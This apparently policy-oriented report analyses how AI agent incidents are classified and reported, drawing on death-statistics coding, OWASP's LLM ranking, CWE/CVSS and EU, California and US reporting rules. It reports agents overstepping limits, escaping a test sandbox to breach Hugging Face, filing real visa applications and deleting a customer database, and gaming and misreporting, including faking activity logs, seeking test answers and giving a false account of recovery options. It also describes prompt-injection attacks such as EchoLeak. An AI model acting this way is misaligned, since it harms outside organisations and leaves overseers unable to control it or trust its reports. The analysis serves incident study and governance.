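Here that gives 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0454, or about 4.5%, which is more than twice the true share. Roughly two thirds of the labels are wrong (29.4 of 45.4 per 1,000 incidents), even though the coders made the right decision on 96.7% of the incidents. At the same error rates, only about 5% of the labels would be wrong for a category with a true share of 40%.

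Trends in the rare category are also hard to see. If its true share doubled to 4%, the observed share would rise by only about a third, to 6.1%. If such incidents stopped, coders would still assign 3% of the remaining incidents to the category.

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false-label rate) / (detection rate − false-label rate)

With the correct rates, this returns 2%, but the result is very sensitive to the false-label rate. An analyst who believed that rate was 2% instead of 3% would estimate a true share of 3.3%, and one who believed it was 4% would estimate 0.7%. To measure the rate well enough, somebody would have to check a large sample of ordinary incidents, which is tedious and easy to put off.

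The most serious agent failures are likely to fall into rare categories, such as an agent deceiving its developer to escape control. Ordinary faults can look similar. Replit's agent gave a false account of the recovery options, but nobody has shown that it was trying to deceive anyone. If coders labeled even a small share of such false statements as deception, those errors could make up most of the category. Wrong labels may also have legal consequences, since a developer covered by California's SB 53 has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

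The labels would still help someone find the serious cases, because reading the 45 labelled incidents instead of all 1,000 would turn up 16 of the 20 real ones. Publishing 45 as the count would be a mistake. A second reader with the same error rates, working independently, would confirm about 13 of the 16 real cases and only one of the 29 false ones. In practice, the second reader would probably remove fewer false cases, because both readers tend to misread an ambiguous definition in the same way.

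Hospital deaths in Colombo, Sri Lanka, show a similar pattern in real data. *Systematic review of statistics on causes of deaths in hospitals* (Rampatige, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a comparison between the registered causes of 602 deaths and the causes that reviewers found in the patients' medical records. In the register, 24 deaths had external causes, such as accidents. The reviewers confirmed one of these and found five others among deaths registered under different causes. By their judgement, external causes accounted for 1% of the deaths rather than 4%, and 23 of the other 596 deaths (3.9%) were wrongly registered as external, which is close to the 3% in the worked example. Six deaths is a very small number, and the reviewers could have missed some because medical records may contain little about how an injury happened.

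### Heart failure and other "garbage codes"

Death statistics provide the best evidence of what happens when people file a cause under one of its effects. Official statistics are supposed to count each death under the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, but doctors often record a later stage, such as heart failure. Heart failure can result from narrowed arteries, lung disease or severe anaemia, and each of these requires different prevention.

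Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates deaths and illness by cause around the world, call such entries "garbage codes". The definition in *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) includes conditions that cannot kill, intermediate stages such as heart failure and sepsis, and vague entries such as "unspecified stroke". Only the intermediate stages resemble the overlap between injections and leaks. "Unspecified stroke" is a residual category, used when nobody recorded the type of stroke.

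Johnson and colleagues found that 16.9% of registered deaths since 1980 had one of the less specific garbage codes, which could cover causes as different as an infection and a road accident. Around 2015, the share ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% across locations. Two countries with the same pattern of disease could therefore publish very different lists of leading causes of death.

Ahern, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the public health utility of global cardiovascular mortality data*, worked out how to reassign deaths that officials had counted under heart failure. These made up 3.1% of the 142 million deaths in their data. The method relies on differences in coding between countries and years:

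1. List the diseases that could plausibly lead to heart failure, such as ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood.
2. For each country and year, take all deaths under heart failure or one of these diseases, and calculate what share each represents.
3. For each disease, fit the line: disease's share = α + β × heart failure's share. The value of α estimates what the disease's share would be if nobody used the heart-failure code.
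4. Drop diseases whose share clearly rises with heart failure's, and repeat the calculation without them.
5. Scale the remaining values of α so that they add up to 1, and divide the heart-failure deaths in those proportions.

The calculation is separate for each sex, for three age groups and for developed and developing countries. It allows for the possibility that doctors miscode some diseases as heart failure more often than others.

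The GBD study uses several methods to reassign deaths to underlying diseases. For deaths coded as sepsis, researchers first use death certificates that list every condition to estimate the fraction of deaths from each underlying disease that involve sepsis. They multiply that fraction by the estimated number of deaths from the disease, then divide the deaths coded as sepsis in proportion to the results. Suppose sepsis is involved in 30% of 1,000 pneumonia deaths and 5% of 2,000 diabetes deaths, or 300 and 100 deaths. If these were the only two diseases, pneumonia would receive 75% of the deaths coded as sepsis and diabetes 25%.

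The researchers divide about 40% of garbage-coded deaths among the plausible causes in proportion to how often each already appears in the data. This simpler method assumes that doctors are equally likely to miscode each of those causes.

Reassignment changes the rankings considerably. Ahern and colleagues ranked causes by age-adjusted death rates in 2005, and Johnson and colleagues ranked them by number of deaths in 2015.

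| Population | Cause of death | Rank before | Rank after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, men | Ischaemic heart disease | 3 | 1 | Ahern and colleagues |
| France, women | Ischaemic heart disease | 2 | 1 | Ahern and colleagues |
| Argentina, men | Hypertensive heart disease | 24 | 10 | Ahern and colleagues |
| Brazil | Ischaemic stroke | 31 | 2 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Japan | Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 9 | 1 | Johnson and colleagues |
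| United States | Opioid use disorders | 141 | 16 | Johnson and colleagues |

The French result is also relevant to the "French paradox", the observation that France has few deaths from heart disease despite a diet rich in fat. After reassignment, the French death rate from ischaemic heart disease rose by 55% for women and 35% for men. Ahern and colleagues suggest that the paradox may be partly due to such deaths being recorded as heart failure.

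Cause-and-effect overlap explains only part of the changes in rank in the table. The "before" rankings leave out garbage codes, so a death coded as "unspecified stroke" did not count as any kind of stroke until the researchers reassigned it. This probably explains much of the jump in Brazil. Johnson and colleagues' rankings also include corrections for misdiagnosed dementia, which may explain part of the change in Japan.

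The new rankings are estimates with no perfect standard to check them against, as Ahern and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that part of their method is circular, because it uses earlier GBD estimates to divide the deaths. If those estimates are too high for one disease, the method reassigns too many deaths to it, and the error carries over into the next round of estimates.

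Some national researchers handle these deaths differently. In Germany, 26% of deaths in 2017 had an ill-defined cause, according to Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues (2021), in *Redistributing ill-defined causes of death*. After they reassigned these deaths, the numbers for stroke, diabetes and lower respiratory infections more than doubled. Dutch researchers decided against reassignment. Hilderink, Plasmans and colleagues (2020), in *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands*, argue that it might suggest more precise knowledge of the causes than anyone has. Coronary heart disease is the fourth most common cause of death in the official Dutch figures. The GBD method attributes twice as many of the same deaths to it, which makes it the most common.

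Hilderink and colleagues also ranked diseases by the years of healthy life that people lose to early death and disability. Coronary heart disease came first on that measure with or without reassignment, so reassignment would not have changed the top priority of a Dutch official who used it.

Reviews of medical records come closer to measuring the distortion, because reviewers re-examine each patient's case instead of applying a formula. In the Colombo comparison, the register listed diabetes as the most common cause of death, with 94 deaths, followed by ischaemic heart disease with 89. The reviewers attributed 127 deaths to ischaemic heart disease and 62 to diabetes, which put diabetes third, just behind liver disease. They moved 22 deaths from diabetes to ischaemic heart disease and 9 in the other direction. Diabetes can lead to heart disease, so some of these changes may reflect different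 judgments about which condition began the chain of events leading to death, while others may be due to mistakes.

Rampatige and colleagues report that, in a national study in Thailand, corrections based on medical records raised the numbers of deaths from HIV and ischaemic heart disease to three or four times the registered figures. Such reviews show that classification errors can change a country's priorities, but not how much of the change comes from overlap between causes and effects, because they also correct wrong diagnoses and missing information.

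### Is medical error the third leading cause of death?

Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, estimated that errors in care kill about 250,000 people a year in the United States, which would make error the third leading cause of death. They noted that the official list of leading causes depends on death certificates and ICD codes. If a patient with pneumonia dies after a nurse gives the wrong drug, the death may count as pneumonia. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* likewise notes that the ICD covers human and system factors poorly, so deaths that involve them are likely to be underreported.

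Medical error and pneumonia belong to different axes, and one death can involve both, so adding an estimate of deaths from error to a list of diseases risks counting some deaths twice. This is not a good reason to reject the claim that error ranks third, because removing those deaths from the disease totals would leave error ranked at least as high. The more serious objections are to the estimate of 250,000 deaths from error.

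Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, object that Makary and Daniel simply combined rates from earlier studies. Healthy Debate (2019) reports that Kaveh Shojania thinks around 2% of deaths is a more accurate figure. The studies behind this view attribute 5.2%, 3.6% and less than 1% of hospital deaths to error, which corresponds to between 15,000 and 35,000 American deaths a year. At that level, error would rank far below third among causes of death.

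Much of the disagreement is about which deaths better care would have prevented. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* defines an adverse event as any unintended injury from medical care, and distinguishes it from an error, which is in principle avoidable. For example, a patient can have a fatal reaction to the right drug at the right dose. Makary and Daniel cite an influential 1999 report that put deaths from error at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. They add that Lucian Leape, one of the researchers behind the data, had argued that 78%, rather than 51%, of some 180,000 deaths from medical treatment were preventable. With the same total, the higher percentage raises the number of preventable deaths from about 92,000 to 140,000.

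Makary and Daniel wanted death certificates to record medical error, according to Healthy Debate. A new field for this would make errors easier to count, but the doctor filling it in would have to judge whether the death was preventable, and the Dutch hospital's reviewers hardly agreed on that.

The dispute has a fairly direct parallel in AI. "Lack of human oversight" could be a contributing factor in almost any agent failure, so a coder who counted every incident where a person might have intervened could make it the leading cause. The count would depend mostly on how confident the coder was that a person would have noticed the problem in time.

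### Incidents that never reach the database

Overlapping categories can produce errors in a ranking by affecting how people sort the incidents in a database. Selective reporting can produce similar errors by affecting which incidents enter the database, but recoding can correct only the errors from overlap.

In the example of 100 incidents, if companies keep half of the 40 mixed incidents secret, the database has only 80. Under the effect-first rule, it still contains 20 incidents coded as injections, the same number as with full reporting, so readers can't tell from the injection count that any incidents are missing. If coders go back and record cause and effect separately, they find 40 injections and 35 leaks. This removes the distortion from overlap, but the true numbers are 60 and 55, because recoding can't recover the 20 missing incidents.

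An analyst can find out which conclusions depend on how overlap is handled by classifying the same records under several rules and seeing which ones change. Conclusions that stay the same under every rule may still be wrong because reports are missing, and checking for this requires outside information, such as a company's internal logs or a survey of users.

AI incident data is likely to have gaps. MIT warns that the AI Incident Database, the source for its tracker, inevitably has some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. The tracker also rates individual incidents, so it cannot capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Failures that neither people nor monitors notice will also be missing from the company's own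 records.

Counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. If 10 of the 40 mixed incidents came from the same flaw at ten customers, merging them would reduce the total from 100 to 91, injections from 60 to 51 and leaks from 55 to 46. This choice is separate from overlap and missing reports, but it can matter as much when one flaw affects a widely used product.

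### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 ranking

These problems can affect real priorities, as OWASP's list for language models shows. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but the 2026 edition, published in August, also used incident data. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, described this in OWASP (2026) as a way to test the community's expertise and sharpen how it prioritises risk.

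The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, citing an interview with Wilson. Automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The final ranking gave three quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one quarter to the incident data. OWASP kept the data's share low so that one unusual year of incidents couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

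Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary that quotes the list at length, describes where the vote and the data agreed and where they did not:

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incident data | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | In agreement with the data | In agreement with the vote | 2 | 2 |
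| Excessive agency | Close to the data | Close to the vote | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Practitioners considered prompt injection the greatest risk, but the incident data contain few cases of it. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because few attempts or incomplete reporting could also produce a low count. Records of blocked attacks would help to distinguish these causes. If defences do lower the count for injection, they may also lower the counts for other categories by different amounts, so the same caution should apply to the rest of the ranking.

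Overlap between categories is another possible explanation. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a vector that can lead to the disclosure of sensitive information, which has its own entry on the list. A classifier limited to one label might well label a case like EchoLeak as disclosure, the term used in the title of its vulnerability record. In the worked example, the effect-first rule left two thirds of the injections out of the injection count because it labeled them by their effects.

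We don't know whether this happened in OWASP's ranking. The three models in the separate *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* could give each incident only one category. If the classifiers behind the ranking worked the same way, overlap could account for part of the gap. To test this, someone could go through the same 6,639 incidents and record whether each one involved an injection, whatever the result. A much higher count would point to overlap. Otherwise, the gap would need another explanation, such as OWASP's point about defences, or reports that describe a leak without explaining how it happened.

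Other entries also overlap. "Hidden context exposure" covers the disclosure of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see. Invicti notes that exposing passwords or similar credentials in this material also counts as sensitive information disclosure. Misinformation and excessive agency can overlap when an agent acts on a model's wrong answer. For example, a model may invent a software fault and file an urgent report, and an engineer then spends hours looking for the fault. The error began as misinformation, but it caused harm because the agent was able to file the report.

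The method of combining the vote and the data can also affect the order. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with these weights, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would score 2.0 and finish ahead of it. If information disclosure was second in both, that method would have put it first. Since prompt injection stayed at the top, OWASP presumably combined the vote and the data in some other way.

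The 2026 ranking is hard to compare with the 2025 list because it is the first to include incident data. An entry could rise because of the new method even if the risk had not changed. Infosecurity Magazine discusses excessive agency, misinformation and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) under the heading of the fastest-growing threats, but the new method is the most likely explanation for the rise of misinformation, which practitioners still ranked near the bottom. Some definitions also changed. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth although its definition became broader, and "system prompt leakage" became the wider "hidden context exposure". A test of whether practitioners changed their minds would have to compare only their votes on entries whose definitions stayed the same.

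OWASP's main advice, which depends less on the order of the list, is that developers should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can reach. An agent without access to confidential files can't leak them, whether the trigger is an injection or an ordinary mistake. In the worked example, that restriction could prevent all 55 leaks, including the 40 classified as injection under the cause-first rule.

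## Which basis of classification serves which user?

OWASP's advice to restrict what an agent can reach is meant for whoever runs the agent. An insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding whether to investigate needs different facts about the same failures than the operator does. Two incidents from 2026 show how much these needs differ.

### Two failures without an attacker

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested internally how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents got out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test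 or attack another company. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

In the other incident, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice version failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

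### Vectors for defenders

A defender can often block an attack route before anyone knows what is wrong inside the agent. If Aim Security had published EchoLeak before Microsoft had a complete fix, companies could have protected themselves by keeping outside email away from Copilot. They would have temporarily lost a useful feature, but they would not have needed to understand how Copilot handled the text. Blocking a route also protects against other faults that attackers could reach the same way, including ones nobody has found yet.

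The main problem with this basis is that many incidents have no vector. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face breach had none, because no outside party had caused its agents to misbehave. For Hugging Face, the vector was a dataset. On 16 July, days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, the company announced that a "malicious dataset" had got into its software. A security team at Hugging Face could act on that information without knowing who or what had sent the dataset. Two organisations can therefore keep accurate records of the same event that differ on whether it had a vector.

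Vector categories also become outdated quickly. Microsoft added categories for plugins and for attacks on computer-use agents only 14 months after its first list. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such continual revision makes records from different periods hard to compare. A broad category such as "content from outside the organisation" would last longer than "plugin" but be less helpful to someone deciding which setting to change.

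### Mechanisms for developers

Developers need failures classified by mechanism so they know what to repair. The visa applications did almost no damage and the Replit deletion destroyed a customer's database, so the two look unrelated when classified by damage. But in both cases a step failed, the agent tried something else, and it had access to a live system when it should have been working on a copy. A developer who noticed the resemblance could apply Replit's repair, which was to separate the live system from the copy.

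Outsiders seldom have the evidence to classify a failure by cause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves a public database with little to enter in a mechanism field.

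Even invited investigators may see only part of a failure. OpenAI gave the research organisations METR and Redwood Research access to study the Hugging Face breach. Their investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could therefore learn much more about the agents than about the organisation, and a coder who relied on their report might record only causes inside the agents.

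The investigators also found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Logs are normally among the best evidence of a mechanism, so a coder should give less weight to any log the agent could have altered. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises the related concern that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable methods to prevent this.

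The company with the best evidence may also have good reasons not to share it. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers could learn from such a report, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against the company.

### Consequences for regulators, insurers and the public

Someone comparing harm from agents with harm from other technologies has little use for categories such as "memory poisoning". A death or a financial loss means much the same whatever caused it, so categories based on effect can cover different systems and decades. Similarly, an insurer that covers lost data has to pay whether an attacker or an ordinary bug caused the loss.

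However, counts of harm combine faults that need different repairs, and they depend on things outside the agent. The visa applications had little effect partly because they were incomplete and nobody processed them. Hugging Face limited the damage by noticing the attack. The same behaviour directed at a company with weaker defences could have done far more harm, and a classification based on consequences would have treated it as a different kind of incident. A near miss may not appear at all, although the fault behind it needs repair just as much.

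### How software security keeps its lists apart

Software security has long used separate systems for these questions. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of mistakes in software and hardware, and the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), a list of attack methods. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

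SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text, shows how the three fit together:

| System | Question | Answer for SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| CAPEC | What does the attacker do? | Enters database commands as input (CAPEC-66) |
| CWE | What mistake makes this possible? | The program passes the input to the database without neutralising the commands (CWE-89) |
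| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | A score that depends on the particular program and what its database holds |

The first two answers share a name, so a single list would probably have merged them into one category. Keeping them separate lets a tester look up the attack and a programmer look up the mistake. CWE entries also list related attack patterns and common consequences, so a reader can move from one axis to another.

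Under CWE's guidance, analysts should map each vulnerability to its root cause, meaning the mistake that made it possible. They should choose the most specific entry that describes that mistake. Each entry has a note on whether analysts should use it for mapping, ranging from "allowed" to "prohibited".

The note for CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", marks its use as "discouraged". Analysts have often used it for any vulnerability that leaks data, but a leak is usually the impact of a mistake rather than the mistake itself, and hundreds of other weaknesses can cause a leak. If SQL injection exposes a customer list, the right entry is CWE-89. If the program never checked whether the user had permission to see the list, the right entry is CWE-862, for missing authorisation. Both cases could go under CWE-200, but a programmer who saw only that label would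 not know what to fix. OWASP's "Sensitive Information Disclosure" has the same problem when people use it to label the cause of an agent failure.

CVSS combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it could do, so it is not quite a pure measure of consequences. In scoring EchoLeak under version 3.1, Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database differed only over impact, so ease of attack contributes 3.9 points to both scores. The database's impact rating adds 3.6, for a score of 7.5. Microsoft's adds 4.7, for a subtotal of 8.6, which the formula multiplies by 1.08 to give 9.3 because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

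A reader who has only the total can't tell whether a flaw is easy to exploit or very damaging, so CVSS publishes the individual answers along with the score. It also rates what an attacker could do, which means it can be used for flaws like EchoLeak that have not harmed anyone.

These three systems only partly suit agent failures. They were designed around weaknesses that somebody might exploit, but the Replit deletion involved no attacker, so anyone scoring it with CVSS would have to answer questions about an attack that never took place. To classify a failure under CWE, an analyst has to identify a mistake. An analyst can do this when a developer has failed to separate outside text from a model's instructions, which CWE now lists as CWE-1427, but often can't when a model has chosen a harmful action and nobody knows why.

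### Reportable incidents in the EU and California

A legislature that requires companies to report incidents also has to choose a basis of classification, and the choice determines which failures the authorities hear about. The EU's AI Act uses consequences. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
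- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident". The axes in this table are an interpretation.

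| Kind of incident | Main axis | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation | Event | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Consequence | Harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Event | Death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Event | Materially increased catastrophic risk, but no harm |

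A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

California's list mixes axes, but this causes less trouble in a reporting law than in a database. A company has to report an incident that meets any of the four definitions, so it doesn't matter if an incident meets two. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. If the report gives a total for each definition, the office will have to decide how to count incidents that meet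 more than one.

Each definition covers incidents that the other leaves out. If an agent did $10 million of damage to a factory and hurt nobody, that could well count as serious harm to property under the EU definition, but it would be only a hundredth of California's threshold for a catastrophe. A model that deceived its developer without harming anyone could be reportable in California but would not meet the EU definition.

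The emphasis on harm in California was partly a political compromise. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" to meet objections from the bill's opponents. Under the final wording, a company whose model weights were stolen would have to report the theft under the first category only if it resulted in death or injury.

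### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four categories, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and no account of the breach describes catastrophic damage.

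The fourth category is less clear. Agents that fake their logs seem to be using deceptive techniques against monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so one could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. A lawyer would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. METR's findings also came out about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs.

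Any legal category based on how a model behaved can be hard to apply soon after an incident. A company usually knows quickly whether somebody has been hurt, but it may take weeks to find out whether a model deceived its monitors. Under SB 53, companies have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and they can amend the report later.

The position in the EU is also uncertain. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. They doubt that OpenAI was obliged to report it, since the breach did not clearly lead to any of the four outcomes. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

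### The visa applications and the federal definition

A week after the visa applications became public, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a definition that requires neither harm nor deception. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for highly capable AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator has set on the task. An incident can meet this definition without affecting anyone outside the company.

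"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies would not treat an agent's response to an attacker's prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They class an event as a control incident when the AI system is the source of the problem and as a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target, and the Hugging Face breach was both.

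The table applies the three definitions to the four main cases. Apart from the California officials' decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations.

| Case | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed | No, according to officials | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| Replit deletion | Probably not, since the data came back | No | Probably |
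| EchoLeak | No, since nobody is known to have been harmed | No | No, since an attacker would direct the agent |

The federal definition fits three of the four cases, but users have to know something about the cause to apply it. Suppose an agent sends confidential files to a stranger. If it was following instructions hidden in a document, the case is not primarily a control incident, but if it had no instructions to send them, it probably is. The company may not be able to tell until it has read everything the agent read. Two companies with identical failures could report them differently because one kept better records.

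People can also disagree about what counts as "significant." Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. Anthropic says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. Both statements can be true, since Hoefer's is about a boundary the model crossed and Anthropic's is about the effects. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as an area for future work.

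### US rules as of December 2026

The federal definition is part of voluntary guidance, and Fischer and Presta report that no US federal law clearly requires companies to disclose such breakouts. But after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's Super Intelligence Force said that reporting incidents immediately was "not optional" for companies. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The task force has since put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists an update to the main federal guidelines on incident response as future work.

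State laws are more definite, though most have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in early 2027 |
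| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in early 2027 |
| White House statement | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Published in October 2026 |

Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a definition that depended on harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but that the final version adopted California's wording. Companies will therefore have one definition to learn for three states, but all three states will have the same gaps. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. A shorter deadline will not affect incidents that fall outside the definition.

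Matias and Zhang also criticise the New York law for identifying the models it covers by the resources used to train them. They argue that an agent's autonomy, tool use and setting would be better guides to risk. A small model with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

For now, companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose and when. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised.

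### Harm thresholds or early warning?

The main argument for requiring harm before an incident must be reported is that a company can usually tell whether somebody has been injured, and an official can check. The requirement also keeps the number of reports manageable. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the law's quarterly risk summaries could become a formality that nobody learns from. The same could happen to incident reports if companies had to file one whenever an agent ignored an instruction.

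However, a high threshold gives officials less clarity than it gives companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If almost nothing is reportable, officials can't tell a company that has had no serious incidents from one that is ignoring the law.

The argument for reporting precursors is that harm arrives late and depends partly on luck. Suppose one in 50 failures of a certain kind injures somebody. If developers had to report only the failures that caused injury, a developer with 20 failures would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of having nothing to report. On average, the authorities would first hear about the problem at the fiftieth failure. If developers had to report every failure, the authorities would hear at the first, but they would also receive 50 times as many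 reports.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both 2026 incidents happened during tests. Some of the companies involved now hold a similar view. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

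The weak point of this proposal is the definition of a near miss. The federal guidance defines one as an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and people are likely to disagree about which occurrences qualify. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed less about the worst plausible outcome of an incident than about any other question. Companies would also be deciding whether to report themselves, and they have an interest in judging a risk to be remote. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

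A law could avoid some of these judgements by naming observable events, such as an agent gaining access to an outside organisation's systems without permission, or altering its own logs. A company would have to report such an event even if it caused no harm and nobody had yet found the mechanism. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but the visa applications were made through a public form, so the law would have missed them unless it also named unauthorised submissions to a government. Legislators would have to keep adding events as agents gained new abilities, the same problem Microsoft has with vectors.

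A definition helps only after somebody notices the failure. In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

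## How could one record hold cause, mechanism and consequence?

Defenders, developers and regulators need different facts about a failure, but one record can serve all of them if it has a field for each kind of fact. Banks already record losses from fraud and failed payments this way, and *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) extends the method to AI agents.

### Politano's scheme for banks

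A bank keeps a risk register, which is a list of things that could go wrong. Politano objects that many registers for AI list prompt injection or hallucination as the risk. These are causes, and the bank suffers a loss only through what the agent then does. The scheme therefore separates three things:

- Causes may overlap, so one incident can have several.
- Each incident gets exactly one primary event, so that nobody counts it twice.
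- Coders record every material impact.

In one of Politano's examples, a customer exploits weak identity checks and an agent pays out a large refund. The cause is "Identity & Privilege Abuse", the event is "External Fraud" and the impact is a financial loss, possibly with customer disputes. Under this division, engineering and security teams are responsible for the causes, business lines are responsible for the events, and senior managers decide how much risk to accept.

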